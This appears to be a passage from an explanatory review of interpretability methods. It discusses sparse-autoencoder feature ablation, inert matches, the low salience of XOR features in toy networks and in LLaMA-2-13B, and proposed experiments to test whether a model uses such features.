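A removal test can also fail because the researcher removes the wrong thing. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, examined this with sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as many mostly inactive features. He trained them on a toy network that compressed 32 known features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. He counted a feature as recovered if some autoencoder feature's direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with its true direction. Then he presented each true feature alone and removed the autoencoder feature that matched it.

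A well-trained autoencoder recovered all 22 features, but two of the matches were never active when their feature was present, so removing them had no effect. A poorly trained one recovered 18, and three of those matches were also inert. The 77% in Bal's abstract comes from an earlier run and counts all 22 matched pairs, including those below the threshold. A check on GPT-2, with a lower threshold of 0.5, found one inert match among seven, which is too few matches to estimate a rate.

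The inert matches were close. The two in the well-trained autoencoder had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. In all five cases, two true features shared one axis and pointed in opposite directions, like the two features in the code h = *a* − *b*. The autoencoder had learned one feature for the axis, which was active only on the positive side. When the true feature on the negative side was active, the learned feature was already zero, so removing it had no effect.

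Steering gave the opposite result. When Bal set the same autoencoder feature to a negative value, the output for the intended true feature changed 143 to 310 times as much as the average of the others. The toy network did represent these features, and its output depended on them, even though removing the autoencoder's version of them had no effect. A researcher who removes an autoencoder's XOR feature and sees no effect should therefore also remove the XOR's direction from the network's activity.

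### Faint features that the network needs

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that a network can use an XOR that accounts for little of its activity. They trained a four-layer network to compute two features of 32-bit strings. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was the parity of four others, which is a four-way XOR. The network computed both without error on new strings.

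In their later paper, Lampinen and colleagues found that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. The network must have used both, because its outputs are weighted sums of that layer's activity. A tenfold difference in variance is a 3.2-fold difference in salience, and larger output weights can compensate for that. But the first two principal components showed only the easy feature, so an analysis limited to them would have missed the hard feature, which was half of what the network computed.

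Part of the gap came from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature first, and that feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had fully learned it. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap shrank but didn't disappear.

Another part of the gap arose because a network can compute an XOR in more than one way. It can compute "*a* or *b*, but not both", or "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". These use different intermediate units, and a mixture of such solutions spreads the variance over many dimensions. The researchers therefore measured the variance explained by all 16 patterns of the four relevant bits instead of by their parity alone. With this measure, and with the hard feature learned first, the gap disappeared.

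The XOR of "Alice" and "not" in LLaMA-2-13B was faint too. That fits with accidental interference, but an XOR that the network computes for a purpose could be just as faint.

Low salience can distort intervention experiments too. Researchers usually intervene on directions found with methods such as principal component analysis, which favour salient features. Lampinen and colleagues also warn that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the effects of others and make that feature look like the only cause of the behaviour. For example, a large change along the direction for "not" could hide any effect of its XOR with the name.

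### The XORs that Marks found

Marks's experiments measured what a probe can read from LLaMA-2-13B. They did not test whether removing the XOR changes the model's output, and none of the intervention studies above tested an arbitrary XOR in a language model. This evidence does not show whether the model uses "has *Alice* XOR has *not*", and it is unclear whether anyone has tried to find out.

In a simple test, a researcher could take every city statement in all four versions, subtract the XOR's average effect from layer 14 onwards, and measure how much the next-word probabilities change. Subtracting an unrelated vector of the same length would show how much change to expect from any disturbance of that size.

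Predicting ordinary text may never require this XOR, so a second experiment should use a task that does. One commenter on Marks's post suggested testing how well a model learns new tasks from its prompt. The prompt could contain statements labelled by the XOR of name and negation, followed by a new statement to label. Suppose the model can do this task, and subtracting the XOR destroys that ability but not the ability to label statements by name or by negation alone. Then the model uses the XOR, at least when a task requires it.
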